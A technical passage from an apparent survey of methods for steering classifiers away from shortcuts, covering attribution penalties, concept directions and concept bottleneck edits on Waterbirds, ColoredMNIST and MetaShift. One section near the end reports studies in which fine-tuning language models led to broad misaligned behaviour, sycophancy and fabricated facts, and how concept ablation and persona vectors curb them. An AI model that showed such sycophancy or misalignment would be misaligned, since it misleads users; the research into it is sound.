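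An L2 penalty gives weak attributions less weight than an L1 penalty does. If the lake covered ten cells with an attribution of 0.05 each, the L1 penalty would still be 0.50, but the L2 penalty would fall from 0.25 to 0.025. A network can therefore reduce an L2 penalty by spreading its use of the lake over many cells. Petryk and colleagues tried both penalties on input gradients and chose L1 because it gave better validation accuracy. When they constrained Grad-CAM maps or attention branches, penalising the area outside CLIP's map worked slightly better than matching the whole map.

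Most of these losses treat legitimate context outside the mask the same way as a shortcut. The energy loss is more lenient because it depends only on the share of attribution inside the box. If the attribution in the box doubled from 1.5 to 3 while the lake's stayed at 0.5, the share inside would rise from 75% to 86%. This leniency helps if reeds are a valid clue, but it also lets the network keep relying on a shortcut. The network could also keep using the lake as evidence against "landbird", because the energy loss ignores negative attributions.

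A mask that is too large does little harm under the outside penalties and the energy loss, because they let the network ignore the water in the box. The losses that match the whole map reward the network for using that water. If the mask is too small and omits a wing, every loss except cross-entropy inside the mask discourages the network from using the wing.

### Boxes, layers and 25 annotated images

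*Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compared four of these losses on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, which can each have several labels. The losses were energy, L1 on the whole map, cross-entropy inside the mask, and L2 outside it. The masks were bounding boxes, which take less work to draw than outlines but include some background.

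One study trained each combination of network, attribution method, layer and loss with three penalty weights. It then compared the trade-offs between classification and localisation, because the best balance depends on the user.

The energy loss gave the highest share of attribution inside the boxes for a given F1 score, and L1 on the whole map usually gave the highest IoU. Both results partly follow from how the losses are defined, since the energy loss is the negative of that share and L1 is lower when attribution fills the box. A more independent test used the object outlines available for some VOC images. The energy loss put a larger share of the in-box attribution on the object itself than L1 did, for every network and layer.

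The results also depended on the network. Attributions at the input pixels of an ordinary ResNet-50 are noisy, and at most 55.8% of the attribution fell inside the boxes, at an F1 of 69.0%. B-cos networks, which are designed to explain each prediction faithfully pixel by pixel, reached 71.7% at an F1 of 79.4%. All the networks scored higher at the last convolutional layer. Training a B-cos network was 1.7 times as fast with the constraint at a middle layer as at the input, and the input-level maps improved about as much either way.

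Drawing boxes on 1% of the VOC training images, 25 in all, was enough to raise the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images did about as well as boxes on all of them. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, results hardly changed with the energy loss but became markedly worse with L1.

Better localisation usually cost some accuracy on these datasets, where the test photographs have the same context as the training photographs. Waterbirds-100% is a more relevant test of shortcuts. Rao and colleagues used boxes on 1% of its training images, about 48, and measured accuracy on the two groups missing from training:

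| Network and constrained layer | Group | No penalty | Energy | L1 on the whole map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | Landbirds on water | 37.2% | 40.4% | 37.0% |
| B-cos, input | Waterbirds on land | 43.4% | 56.1% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-50, input | Landbirds on water | 39.6% | 42.4% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-50, input | Waterbirds on land | 53.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-50, last | Landbirds on water | 39.6% | 56.1% | 57.1% |
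| ResNet-50, last | Waterbirds on land | 53.7% | 60.7% | 55.4% |

Their main results list waterbirds on land as the worst group, with a gain of 12.7 points for the B-cos network, but landbirds on water did worse and gained only 3.2 points. The B-cos network had the best maps on VOC, but the ordinary ResNet-50 improved more when constrained at its last layer, so good localisation on ordinary photographs didn't predict which network would benefit most here.

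Rao and colleagues also ran the background task from Petryk and colleagues, with the masks reversed. On mismatched images, every answer matches either the bird or the background. For waterbirds on land, the B-cos network's answers matched the bird in 43.4% of cases without a penalty, 56.1% with masks on the bird and 37.2% with masks on the background. Both sets of masks shifted the answers in the intended direction, but neither made the network consistently follow the bird or the background.

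### Classify first, then align

Yang's undergraduate honours thesis at Brown University, from May 2026, uses a KL divergence and reports much larger gains. The method, Right for the Right Regions (R4RR), compares the classifier's class activation map for the correct label with a WeCLIP+ map:

1. The classifier trains on the labels alone for a number of epochs (passes through the data).
2. The optimiser restarts with a new learning rate, and the alignment loss joins the classification loss.
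3. For each image, software sets negative values in the class activation map to zero, scales the map to run from 0 to 1, and turns it into a distribution $Q$ with a softmax over the grid cells.
4. It shrinks the WeCLIP+ map to the same grid and divides it by its sum to get the target distribution $P$.
5. Training minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)$.

The table gives accuracy on the worst group, or on the worst class for the meat photographs. AFR (Automatic Feature Reweighting) retrains only a network's last layer, giving more weight to training images that the network predicts poorly.

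| Method | Waterbirds-95% | Waterbirds-100% | Red meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.2% | 40.3% | 48.0% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| GALS, tuned again | 76.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| R4RR | 87.1% | 84.8% | 60.9% |

AFR did best when the training set contained exceptions to the shortcut, but without them it did no better than ordinary training. R4RR lost only about two points between the two versions of Waterbirds.

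The GALS row shows the best of several variants, each tuned for 50 trials. For Waterbirds, the best variant takes its maps from CLIP's transformer. With the original GALS maps, Yang got only 38.1% on Waterbirds-100%, well below the score Petryk and colleagues reported. The reason for the gap is unclear, but it doesn't affect the comparison with R4RR because the variant in the table matches the score they reported.

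The order of training had a large effect on Waterbirds-100%. Using both losses from the start gave 63.4% on the worst group, while training on alignment alone before adding the labels gave 44.6%. On Waterbirds-95%, these two schedules scored 65.9% and 67.6%, both below ordinary training.

Yang and colleagues had used the alignment-first order in their 2025 work on digits, but with the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$. This heavily penalises evidence where the target is close to zero and penalises a map less for covering only part of the object, so it is closer to an outside penalty. The 2026 direction mainly penalises missing parts of the target.

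Learning the labels first helps, even though the network can learn the shortcut during that time. Yang suggests that a brief warm-up gives alignment a stable representation to refine. The warm-up was not always brief, however. The tuned schedule added alignment after 73 of 200 epochs on Waterbirds-100% and 109 of 200 on Waterbirds-95%, but after only two of 150 on the meat photographs. Another possible reason is that a class activation map means little until the output weights have learned to separate the classes. Before then, a network could satisfy the alignment loss by detecting birds of any kind, and later use the background to tell the two classes apart.

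On Waterbirds-100%, R4RR with the original GALS maps scored 76.2%, compared with 40.9% for the GALS loss with WeCLIP+ maps, so the training method mattered more than the maps there. On the meat photographs, R4RR with the GALS maps scored lower on the worst class (52.3%) than the GALS loss with WeCLIP+ maps (57.4%). Better maps seem to matter more in cluttered pictures.

The loss and the schedule both changed in these comparisons, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Without the warm-up, R4RR scores 63.4%, only about six points above the best GALS variant. Much of the gain on Waterbirds-100% may therefore come from the schedule, but Yang didn't test the GALS loss after a warm-up.

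### What the softmax leaves outside the bird

The softmax in step 3 limits how concentrated the map can look. If $s_i$ is the scaled value of cell $i$, its share is

$$Q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Since $s_i$ lies between 0 and 1, no cell can get more than $e \approx 2.72$ times the share of another. On the 7 by 7 grid of a ResNet-50, suppose the bird covers 10 cells. The best possible map has a value of 1 on those cells and 0 on the other 39, so the share on the bird is

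$$\frac{10e}{10e + 39} \approx 0.41$$

The loss counts 59% of this map's evidence as outside the bird, even though the map is zero there. This is a limit of the measure and doesn't require the network to draw that share of its evidence from the background. Dividing the map by its sum, as R4RR does with the WeCLIP+ map, would give the bird 100%.

If the target is spread evenly over the 10 cells, the loss for the perfect map is $-\log 0.41 \approx 0.89$. For the worst map, with 1 everywhere except on the bird, it is 2.45. The softmax confines the loss to this narrow range, whereas a KL divergence without the softmax becomes infinite when the map is zero on any cell in the target. But the narrow range also weakens the training signal. The derivative of the loss with respect to $s_i$ is $Q_i - P_i$, which never exceeds 0.1 in size in this example.

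That may be one reason the tuned weight on Waterbirds-100% was so large, at 495.61. Multiplying $s_i$ by 5 before the softmax would raise the largest possible share on the bird to 97%, but it would also increase the penalties for incomplete maps.

### Choosing the weight

The weights in use differ by a factor of more than a billion:

| Source | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | squared gradients outside the mask | usually 1,000 |
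| Petryk and colleagues | absolute gradients, weighted by CLIP's map | 1,000 or 10,000 |
| Rao and colleagues | energy | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Rao and colleagues | squared attribution outside the mask | 0.000005 to 0.00005 |
| Yang and colleagues | KL divergence, alignment first | 8 or 160 at the start |
| Yang | KL divergence, classification first | 11 to 496 |

These numbers can't be compared directly because the losses have different scales. For example, the energy loss always lies between −1 and 0, but squared attributions are summed over every pixel outside the mask, and a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels.

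The choice of weight also depends on the number of annotated images. With boxes on 1% of the Waterbirds images, Rao and colleagues multiplied the weight by 100 to keep the two parts of the loss in proportion. Yang and colleagues also increased the weight during training, adding a tenth of its starting value after each epoch of the joint phase. By the end of the 30 epochs, it was more than two and a half times what it had been at the start.

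A penalty on the size of gradients can make accuracy collapse because a classifier that gives every image the same answer has no gradients to penalise. With two equally likely classes, such a classifier has a cross-entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose the best useful classifier has a cross-entropy of $c$ and a penalty of $r$. The constant answer has the lower total loss when

$$\lambda > \frac{\log 2 - c}{r}$$

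Even a network that uses only the bird may have a small penalty, for example because the mask cuts off a wing tip. If $c = 0.1$ and $r = 0.001$, the constant answer has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 590. A more accurate mask reduces $r$, so $\lambda$ can be larger before this happens.

Losses based on shares don't reward shrinking every attribution, because dividing them all by 100 leaves the shares unchanged. Too much weight on the penalty can still hurt if the network learns to highlight birds without learning to tell them apart. Yang warns that strong alignment early in training can have this effect.

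R4RR was not very sensitive to moderate changes in the weight. On Waterbirds-100%, reducing the weight by a quarter lowered worst-group accuracy from 84.8% to 82.5%, and raising it by a quarter gave 85.1%. The tuned value was almost at the top of the 1 to 500 range that Yang searched, so a larger weight might do as well or better.

### Tuning without exceptions to the shortcut

These settings were tuned using information that a user may not have. Yang's validation set for Waterbirds-100% has 600 mismatched images out of 1,199, and Yang chose the learning rates, the weight and the length of the warm-up using accuracy averaged over the four groups. Petryk and colleagues didn't use group labels to choose settings, but their validation images also included both mismatched groups.

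Validation images that contain the shortcut give no reason to use a penalty and may favour a weight near zero, as with cross-validation for the asthma column. Rao and colleagues removed the mismatched images from their validation set to avoid this leak, so their smaller gains are more representative of what a user could expect. But their results aren't directly comparable with Yang's, because they had masks for only 1% of the training images.

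Without such images, a user can set the weight in several other ways:

- **Match the sizes of the losses**, as Ross and colleagues did. This gives only a rough value.
- **Transfer settings from another dataset.** Yang used the tuned weight from Waterbirds-100% on Decoy MNIST and reached 96.6% accuracy, compared with 45.9% for ordinary training. The transfer still depends on having exceptions in the first dataset.
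- **Include the maps in the score.** Yang and colleagues multiplied validation accuracy by one minus the alignment loss. They caution that this score is useful only for ranking settings, because the KL divergence has no upper limit and can make it negative.
- **Limit the loss of accuracy.** When choosing networks for their example pictures, Rao and colleagues took the one with the best localisation among those that lost at most five points of F1.

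The last two methods select for better maps, so they work only if networks with better maps also have better decision rules. A more direct check would use images in which someone has changed the shortcut, such as birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Even a small set could show that a network still relies on the background. But a user with 600 such images could also train on them, and would then need to compare the penalty with simpler methods, such as retraining the last layer on balanced data.

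## Features that no region isolates

A mask can specify which region of an image a classifier should use, but not which property of that region. It cannot separate colour from shape in ColoredMNIST digits, or race from age in a face, because the two features in each pair occupy the same pixels.

Heat maps also cannot separate features that occupy the same region. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a network that scored 100% on the training images of a coloured digit dataset and 23% on the test images. It classified a zero as a nine because the zero had the colour of the training nines. The Grad-CAM map correctly highlighted the digit, so a person checking the map would have had nothing to correct.

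Exact masks helped little on CLEVR-Hans3, a dataset of rendered scenes that Stammer and colleagues built for this problem. Scenes in its first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The large cube is always grey in the training and validation images, but has a random colour in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on validation and 70.3% on the test. Training with masks of the relevant objects moved its heat maps onto those objects, but test accuracy rose only to 70.8%. On a version with seven classes, masks raised test accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%, so some of the errors there depended on which image regions the network used.

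### Coordinates and directions

A mask cannot separate two features that depend on the same pixels. For example, suppose a classifier takes two grey pixels as input and outputs $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Overall brightness is the shortcut, and the contrast between the pixels is the core feature. Brightening both pixels by $\epsilon$ changes the output by $(w_1 + w_2)\epsilon$, so the classifier ignores brightness whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, as in $f = x_1 - x_2$.

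For a linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, a gradient penalty with a mask over both pixels adds $\lambda(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$ to the loss, which discourages using contrast as well as brightness. The penalty $\lambda(w_1 + w_2)^2$ is zero for $f = x_1 - x_2$ and positive for any rule that responds to brightness. It penalizes the gradient along the direction $(1, 1)$, whereas a mask can only select individual inputs.

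Another solution is to give the unwanted feature its own input. Stammer and colleagues used a two-part network. The first part lists the shape, size, material and colour of each object, and the second classifies the scene from those lists. "Grey" is then a separate input to the second part, so one rule, "never use grey", can apply to every image. Adding a gradient penalty based on this rule raised test accuracy on the first class from 53.0% to 83.5%.

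However, accuracy averaged over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%, so accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to 83% on average. Giving the network the complete class rules raised the three-class average to 91.3%. The first part of the network also had to learn the attributes from labelled scenes, as in many concept bottleneck models.

### Five results on coloured digits

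Yang and colleagues compare five ways of training a small network on ColoredMNIST. Guessing would score 10%.

| Method | Guidance besides the labels | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 0.1% |
| Input gradient penalty | single pixels should not matter | 0.1% |
| CDEP | single pixels should not matter | 31.0% |
| Concept distillation | example images of colours, plus the rule about pixels | 50.93% |
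| Maps from language | the word "digit", plus a step that keeps only edges | 64.88% |

With ordinary training, the network scores far below chance because the test images reverse the training colours, so colour leads it to the wrong digit almost every time.

The rule about single pixels comes from Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*. A single pixel of a stroke carries colour but not shape, so they used CDEP, which can score the contribution of a chosen set of pixels, to penalise single pixels and leave larger groups alone. The same rule did not help with input gradients, possibly because an input gradient has no separate score for a group. Expected gradients reached 10% accuracy, but only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give every image the same answer. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to a single colour channel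 would have solved the task.

The prompt for the language-derived maps doesn't mention colour or shape. The knowledge that shape defines a digit comes from the edge step, which Yang and colleagues added for ColoredMNIST but not for Decoy MNIST. The band along the edge still includes coloured pixels, so it steers the network towards outlines but doesn't prevent the network from using their colour.

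The gap between the last two methods is also uncertain. The figures for the other four methods are identical to those in *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023), which suggests that Yang and colleagues copied them instead of training those networks again. Differences in architecture or training could account for part of the gap.

### Finding the direction of a concept

A network layer's activations for an image form a list of numbers, and a concept such as "red" may correspond to a direction in the space of those lists. In 2018, Kim and colleagues proposed the usual way of finding such a direction. Someone collects images with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is called a *concept activation vector*.

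The direction that best separates images with a concept from images without it can differ from the direction in which adding the concept moves the activations. Suppose a bandage in a photograph raises one neuron's activation by 1, and changes in lighting raise or lower the activations of this neuron and a second one equally. A linear classifier can cancel out the lighting by subtracting the second activation from the first. This gives the direction $(1, -1)$, although adding a bandage moves the activations along $(1, 0)$.

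Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, avoid this error by computing

$$h = \sum_{x} \big(a(x) - \bar{a}\big)\big(t(x) - \bar{t}\,\big)$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation for image $x$, $t(x)$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and the bars mark averages. The result points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. To check it, they added known artefacts to images and measured how the activations changed. In one network, the cosine between $h$ and the average change was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for directions from linear classifiers.

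The direction can also include unrelated features that the classifier has learned to associate with the concept. If every red training image is a zero, the classifier's direction for "red" may include features of zeros. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute the direction from the activations of a teacher, the image network DINO, after a small network maps them into the classifier's space. On ColoredMNIST, this raised accuracy from 26.97% to 41.83%. With a small teacher trained only on grey digits, accuracy was 23.6%, which they attribute to the lack of colour in that teacher's training data.

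A phrase can supply a direction too, if something connects the classifier's activations to CLIP. Suppose that a matrix $W$ turns an activation $a$ into an approximate CLIP image vector, and that $t$ is CLIP's vector for a phrase. Ignoring the scaling of the vectors, the match between image and phrase is

$$t \cdot (Wa) = (W^\top t) \cdot a$$

so $W^\top t$ serves as the concept's direction in the classifier. Subtracting the vector for "a digit" from the one for "a red digit" would remove some of what the two phrases share. Gupta and colleagues doubt that CLIP's space would work for concepts with unclear definitions, such as shading.

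Their experiments and those of Dreyer and colleagues use images instead of phrases to specify concepts. For ColoredMNIST, the concept of colour came from flat coloured patches contrasted with white shapes on black, and accuracy was highest with 150 images. A person who writes "ignore the colour" would still need to find or generate such examples.

### Penalising the slope along a direction

Once the direction is known, Dreyer and colleagues penalise the derivative of the output along it:

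$$L_{RR}(x) = \big(\nabla_a \tilde{f}(a(x)) \cdot h\big)^2$$

Here $\tilde{f}$ is the part of the network above the chosen layer. This is the brightness penalty from the two-pixel example, applied to the network's internal activations. The layers up to the chosen one stay fixed during fine-tuning so that $h$ keeps its meaning. The network therefore still encodes the concept, and only the layers that use it change.

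Gupta and colleagues instead penalise the absolute cosine of the angle between a gradient and the concept direction, which does not depend on the gradient's length. If the gradient is 2 along colour and 2 along shape, its cosine with colour is 0.71. Raising the shape component to 20 lowers the cosine to 0.10, although the slope along colour is still 2 and the squared derivative is still 4. But if the network becomes less sensitive to every feature in equal proportion, the squared derivative falls while the cosine stays the same.

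The two methods also take gradients of different quantities. Dreyer and colleagues use the network's output. The main version of concept distillation uses the average squared distance between an image's activation and several typical activations for its class, so its penalty constrains the output only indirectly.

Dreyer and colleagues compared their penalty with the input gradient penalty on four shortcuts. Two of these spread over the whole image, so a mask for either has to cover all of it. For one, they brightened the hand X-rays of one age group, and for the other, they hid a message in the lowest bits of the pixel values in skin photographs. The other two shortcuts were a timestamp on photographs and, in celebrity portraits, collars, which are rare among people with blond hair. The table gives a VGG network's accuracy on test images that contain the shortcut, whatever their label.

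| Shortcut | No penalty | Input gradient penalty | Penalty along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8% | 49.8% | 77.7% |
| Hidden message | 34.9% | 42.8% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp | 43.5% | 49.6% | 62.6% |
| Collar | 82.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |

The advantage is largest for brightness, where the corrected network came within about a point of its accuracy on unaltered X-rays, and smallest for collars, which a mask can cover. With the hidden message, the network still did much worse than on unaltered photographs (74.3%). A ResNet-18 gained as much as VGG on bright X-rays but lost four points on ordinary ones. Dreyer and colleagues expect strong penalties to do harm when the direction is inaccurate or overlaps with useful features.

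Another approach is to set the component along $h$ to a typical value at test time, without any penalty. On bright X-rays, this worked as well as the penalty for VGG (77.4% accuracy) but badly for EfficientNet (35.1%, compared with 70.3% with the penalty). Removing a direction suddenly can disrupt later layers, while fine-tuning gives them a chance to adapt.

A penalty on the output can also apply to only one class. In the photographs, the timestamp was a shortcut for "tench", a kind of fish, but related features are useful for recognising a digital clock. Penalising only the tench output preserved accuracy on clocks and similar classes, whereas methods that changed the activations for every class reduced it. An instruction like "ignore the timestamp when deciding whether this is a tench" can therefore be translated directly into a penalty on the tench output. The penalty added about 20%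 to VGG's training time, compared with 73% for input gradients.

The evidence from Gupta and colleagues is more mixed. With the concept loss alone, the network scored 41.83% on ColoredMNIST, and the 50.93% in the comparison also required a gradient penalty with the rule about single pixels. When they gave the test digits random colours instead of reversed ones, the network scored 46.6%, compared with 16.6% after ordinary training. It evidently relied less on colour, but a network that ignored colour and read shapes well should come close to the roughly 98% that networks usually score on plain digits.

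They also report that a sensitivity score for colour, the share of images on which the derivative along the concept is positive, fell from 0.52 to 0.21. Dreyer and colleagues point out that an insensitive network should score about 0.5 and that the score ignores the size of the derivative. The drop to 0.21 could therefore mean that colour now tends to push the output the other way, so the accuracies are better evidence.

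Age is a harder concept than colour. Gupta and colleagues trained a network to classify gender on portraits of young women and old men, then tested it on old women and young men. Penalising the age direction raised accuracy from 56.9% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). They could not compare this with the pixel-based penalties because nobody can write a rule for age in terms of pixels.

### Naming an attribute while fine-tuning CLIP

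Language plays a more direct part when the classifier is CLIP, which already compares images with phrases. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) use words to describe both the classes and the shortcut. An object detector lists attributes found in the training images, and software checks whether CLIP's accuracy on a class drops when one is absent. A person then decides whether that attribute is spurious. Yellow might be a fair clue for a taxi, for instance, but a baby's face should not be necessary to recognise a pacifier.

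Their loss pulls together vectors from the same group and pushes apart vectors from different groups. For a vector $u$, another vector $p$ from its group and a set $Q$ of vectors from other groups, each term has the form

$$-\log \frac{e^{u \cdot p/\tau}}{\sum_{p'} e^{u \cdot p'/\tau} + \sum_{q \in Q} e^{u \cdot q/\tau}}$$

where $p'$ runs over the members of the same group and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes near from distant vectors. Some terms group examples by class and others by the spurious attribute. The attribute terms can use phrases alone, or images if someone has labelled their backgrounds. Training changes only the final layers that project images and texts into their shared space.

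The loss is meant to stop the class name from matching the attribute. It contains no derivative of the output and no penalty on reliance. It also doesn't erase the background, because pushing groups apart can make the attribute easier to decode.

On Waterbirds, naming the attribute had little effect on accuracy beyond that of ordinary fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss:

| Training | ResNet-50, worst group | Transformer, worst group |
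|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 44.9% | 34.0% |
| Standard classification loss | 54.4% | 58.1% |
| CLIP's own loss | 77.1% | 89.7% |
| Added terms, attribute in words | 77.5% | 89.7% |
| Added terms, labelled backgrounds | 77.5% | 90.5% |

The paper's headline gains of 23 and 32 points are relative to the standard classification loss. The explanations changed much more than the accuracy. The ResNet's worst-group score for how well its Grad-CAM maps matched the birds, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.128 with CLIP's own loss to 0.499 with the attribute given in words. On pacifiers, the method again produced better maps, but its worst-group accuracy was 96.2%, the same as with the standard classification loss. Yang, Nushi and colleagues take the maps as a sign that the model uses better evidence, but the accuracies are little evidence that its decisions changed.

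### Removing or adding a direction in a language model

Fine-tuning a language model can also teach it something the training data did not intend, such as general misbehaviour after training on insecure code. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, look for directions in the model's activations and read the texts that activate each one most strongly. They select directions that seem to represent unwanted concepts and remove them during fine-tuning. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the activation $z$ becomes

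$$z' = z - (v \cdot z)\,v$$

On the insecure code task, this reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data or lowering performance on the training task.

Unlike a penalty, ablation cannot be traded against accuracy. While it is active, moving $z$ along $v$ leaves $z'$ unchanged, so the derivative along $v$ is exactly zero. But the finished model runs without the ablation, and the loss doesn't require it to ignore $v$ then. If the next layer multiplies $z'$ by a weight matrix, plain gradient descent doesn't change the matrix's response to $v$, because $z'$ has no component along $v$. Ablation can therefore stop fine-tuning from adding reliance on a concept at that point in the network, but it doesn't remove reliance that the model already had. The penalty from Dreyer and colleagues is meant to remove that existing reliance.

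*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts. A language model turns the description into opposing instructions and test questions. The trait's direction in activation space is the average activation for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that don't. Dreyer and colleagues use a similar difference of averages for images.

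One use of the direction is to add it to the activations during fine-tuning:

$$z' = z + \alpha v$$

Adding the vector during training seems to encourage the trait, but it also supplies what the training data would otherwise push the model to learn. The researchers stop adding the vector after training. In their experiments, this method limited the growth of unwanted traits and preserved general ability better than subtracting the vector from the finished model. Adding a constant vector doesn't force the derivative along $v$ towards zero, so the model may remain sensitive to that direction.

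## Deleting a named concept from a concept bottleneck model

Directions in a network's activations overlap, so removing one concept without affecting others is hard. A *concept bottleneck model* avoids part of this problem by giving each named concept a separate score and predicting the label from those scores alone. To remove a concept, a person sets its weight to zero.

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020, using images that people had labelled for every concept. Each image in CUB, the collection of bird photographs used to build Waterbirds, had labels for 112 concepts. Later methods get the concepts and their scores from language models and vision-language models instead.

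### Building the bottleneck from words

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert an existing image classifier in three steps:

1. **List concepts.** The language model GPT-3 receives three requests for each class. It lists the features most important for recognising the class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Software then removes long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too close to a class name.
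2. **Score images.** CLIP scores every training image against every concept. A linear layer on top of the existing network learns to reproduce each concept's pattern of scores across the images.
3. **Predict the label.** A second linear layer predicts the class from the concept scores. A penalty sets most of its weights to exactly zero, leaving 25 to 35 per class.

If $s_j(x)$ is the score of concept $j$ for image $x$, the output for one class is

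$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j\, s_j(x)$$

The ImageNet version, with 4,505 concepts, reached 71.95% accuracy, compared with 76.13% for the original network. Asking for things seen around a class can add shortcuts to the concept list, since "water" is an obvious answer for a duck. For the birds in CUB, Oikarinen and colleagues asked only for important features.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduces LaBo, which uses GPT-3 to write 500 sentences about each class. LaBo splits the sentences into short phrases and selects up to 50 per class as concepts, favouring phrases that fit few classes and differ from one another. CLIP's scores for these concepts go directly into the last layer. A softmax makes all of that layer's weights positive, so every concept has some effect on every class's score. Averaged over 11 datasets, LaBo was slightly less accurate than a linear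 classifier on CLIP's image features when both used all the training data (85.7% against 87.4%), but much more accurate with one training image per class (63.4% against 51.7%).

*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses the detector Grounding DINO to look for each concept in the training images. It drops concepts that the detector never finds and trains the concept layer to predict whether the detector found each remaining concept in an image.

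For text, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, 2024) ask ChatGPT for concepts and score each text by its similarity to each concept's name. A small language model learns to reproduce the scores, and a sparse linear layer makes the prediction. Their model classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 98.1% accuracy, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning (97.8%).

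### Tables without dogs

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) ran the main editing experiments in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. They represented each concept as a vector in a trained network's activation space, using either example images or CLIP's vector for a phrase. A concept's score measures how far an image's activation extends along that vector.

The test used MetaShift, a dataset that groups photographs of an object by what else appears in them. In one scenario, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, and the test photographs of tables contained cats instead. The edit set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. A second version also scaled up the class's remaining positive weights so that their total matched the total before the edit. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten such scenarios. The last column is for a variant of the model with a second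 route from the network's features to the label.

| Edit | Bottleneck only | With a second route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Weight set to zero | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Set to zero, others scaled up | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuning on images like the test images | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Deletion with scaling achieved almost half the gain from fine-tuning without any new images, but results varied widely between scenarios. For cars photographed with cats in training and dogs in testing, it raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, as much as fine-tuning did. It did not change accuracy for beds photographed with dogs in training and cats in testing. In three scenarios, setting the weight to zero without scaling lowered accuracy.

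These edits required knowing the shortcut, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran a study with 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers. For each of nine scenarios, participants saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They didn't know what the shortcut was or how accurate the model was. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts in 34 seconds.

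| Deletion | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0% |
| Random choice from the same ten concepts | 60.4% |
| Participants' choice | 71.9% |
| Best choice at each step, using test images | 74.0% |

Every participant improved the model on average, and eight improved it in all nine scenarios. Since random deletions lowered accuracy, the gain depended on people recognising which concepts didn't belong.

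An edit could also raise accuracy on one class by making the model choose that class more often, but the results for keyboards photographed with cats suggest that this effect was small. In the variant with a second route, the participants' deletions raised accuracy on keyboards from 52.0% to 78.8%, while average accuracy on the other four classes fell by less than one percentage point.

Sun and colleagues deleted the concept "overpriced" from a model that classifies Yelp reviews, which changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews called something overpriced, so the concept had the influence its name suggests. But this count doesn't measure whether complaints about prices can still lower the output through other concepts.

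Oikarinen and colleagues edited weights to fix individual mistakes rather than to remove a known shortcut. Five edits changed ten weights in their ImageNet model, correcting 38 validation predictions and making 17 correct ones wrong.

### Webbed feet, water and reeds

None of these edits involved refitting the other weights on the training data. Refitting them can bring the shortcut back, although it seems a natural next step because they were originally fitted together with the deleted weight.

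Suppose a bottleneck has three concepts: "webbed feet", "water" and "reeds". The label is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, which are equally common, and every score has mean 0 and variance 1. Webbed feet are small and often hidden, and their score has a correlation of 0.6 with the label. The water score has a correlation of 0.9 with the label. The reeds score has a correlation of 0.8 with the water score and adds no information about the bird once the water score is known, so its correlation with the label is $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$. If feet and scenery are related only through the label, the correlation between feet and reeds is $0.6 \times 0.72 = 0.432$.

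Fitting the label by least squares gives weights of 0.16 for webbed feet, 0.81 for water and 0 for reeds. If someone deletes "water" and refits, the two remaining weights must satisfy

$$w_{\text{feet}} + 0.432\, w_{\text{reeds}} = 0.6, \qquad 0.432\, w_{\text{feet}} + w_{\text{reeds}} = 0.72$$

The solution is 0.36 for feet and 0.57 for reeds. The last column of the table shows how much the output changes if the same bird appears in a scene with a water score one unit higher and a reeds score 0.8 higher.

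| | Webbed feet | Water | Reeds | Effect of scenery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| "Water" deleted | 0.16 | – | 0 | 0 |
| "Water" deleted, rest scaled up | 0.97 | – | 0 | 0 |
| "Water" deleted, rest refitted | 0.36 | – | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| "Water" and "reeds" deleted, rest refitted | 0.60 | – | – | 0 |

After refitting, the scenery keeps more than half of its effect through "reeds", much as the inhaler column replaced asthma. The original weights would not have revealed this, because the weight on "reeds" was zero.

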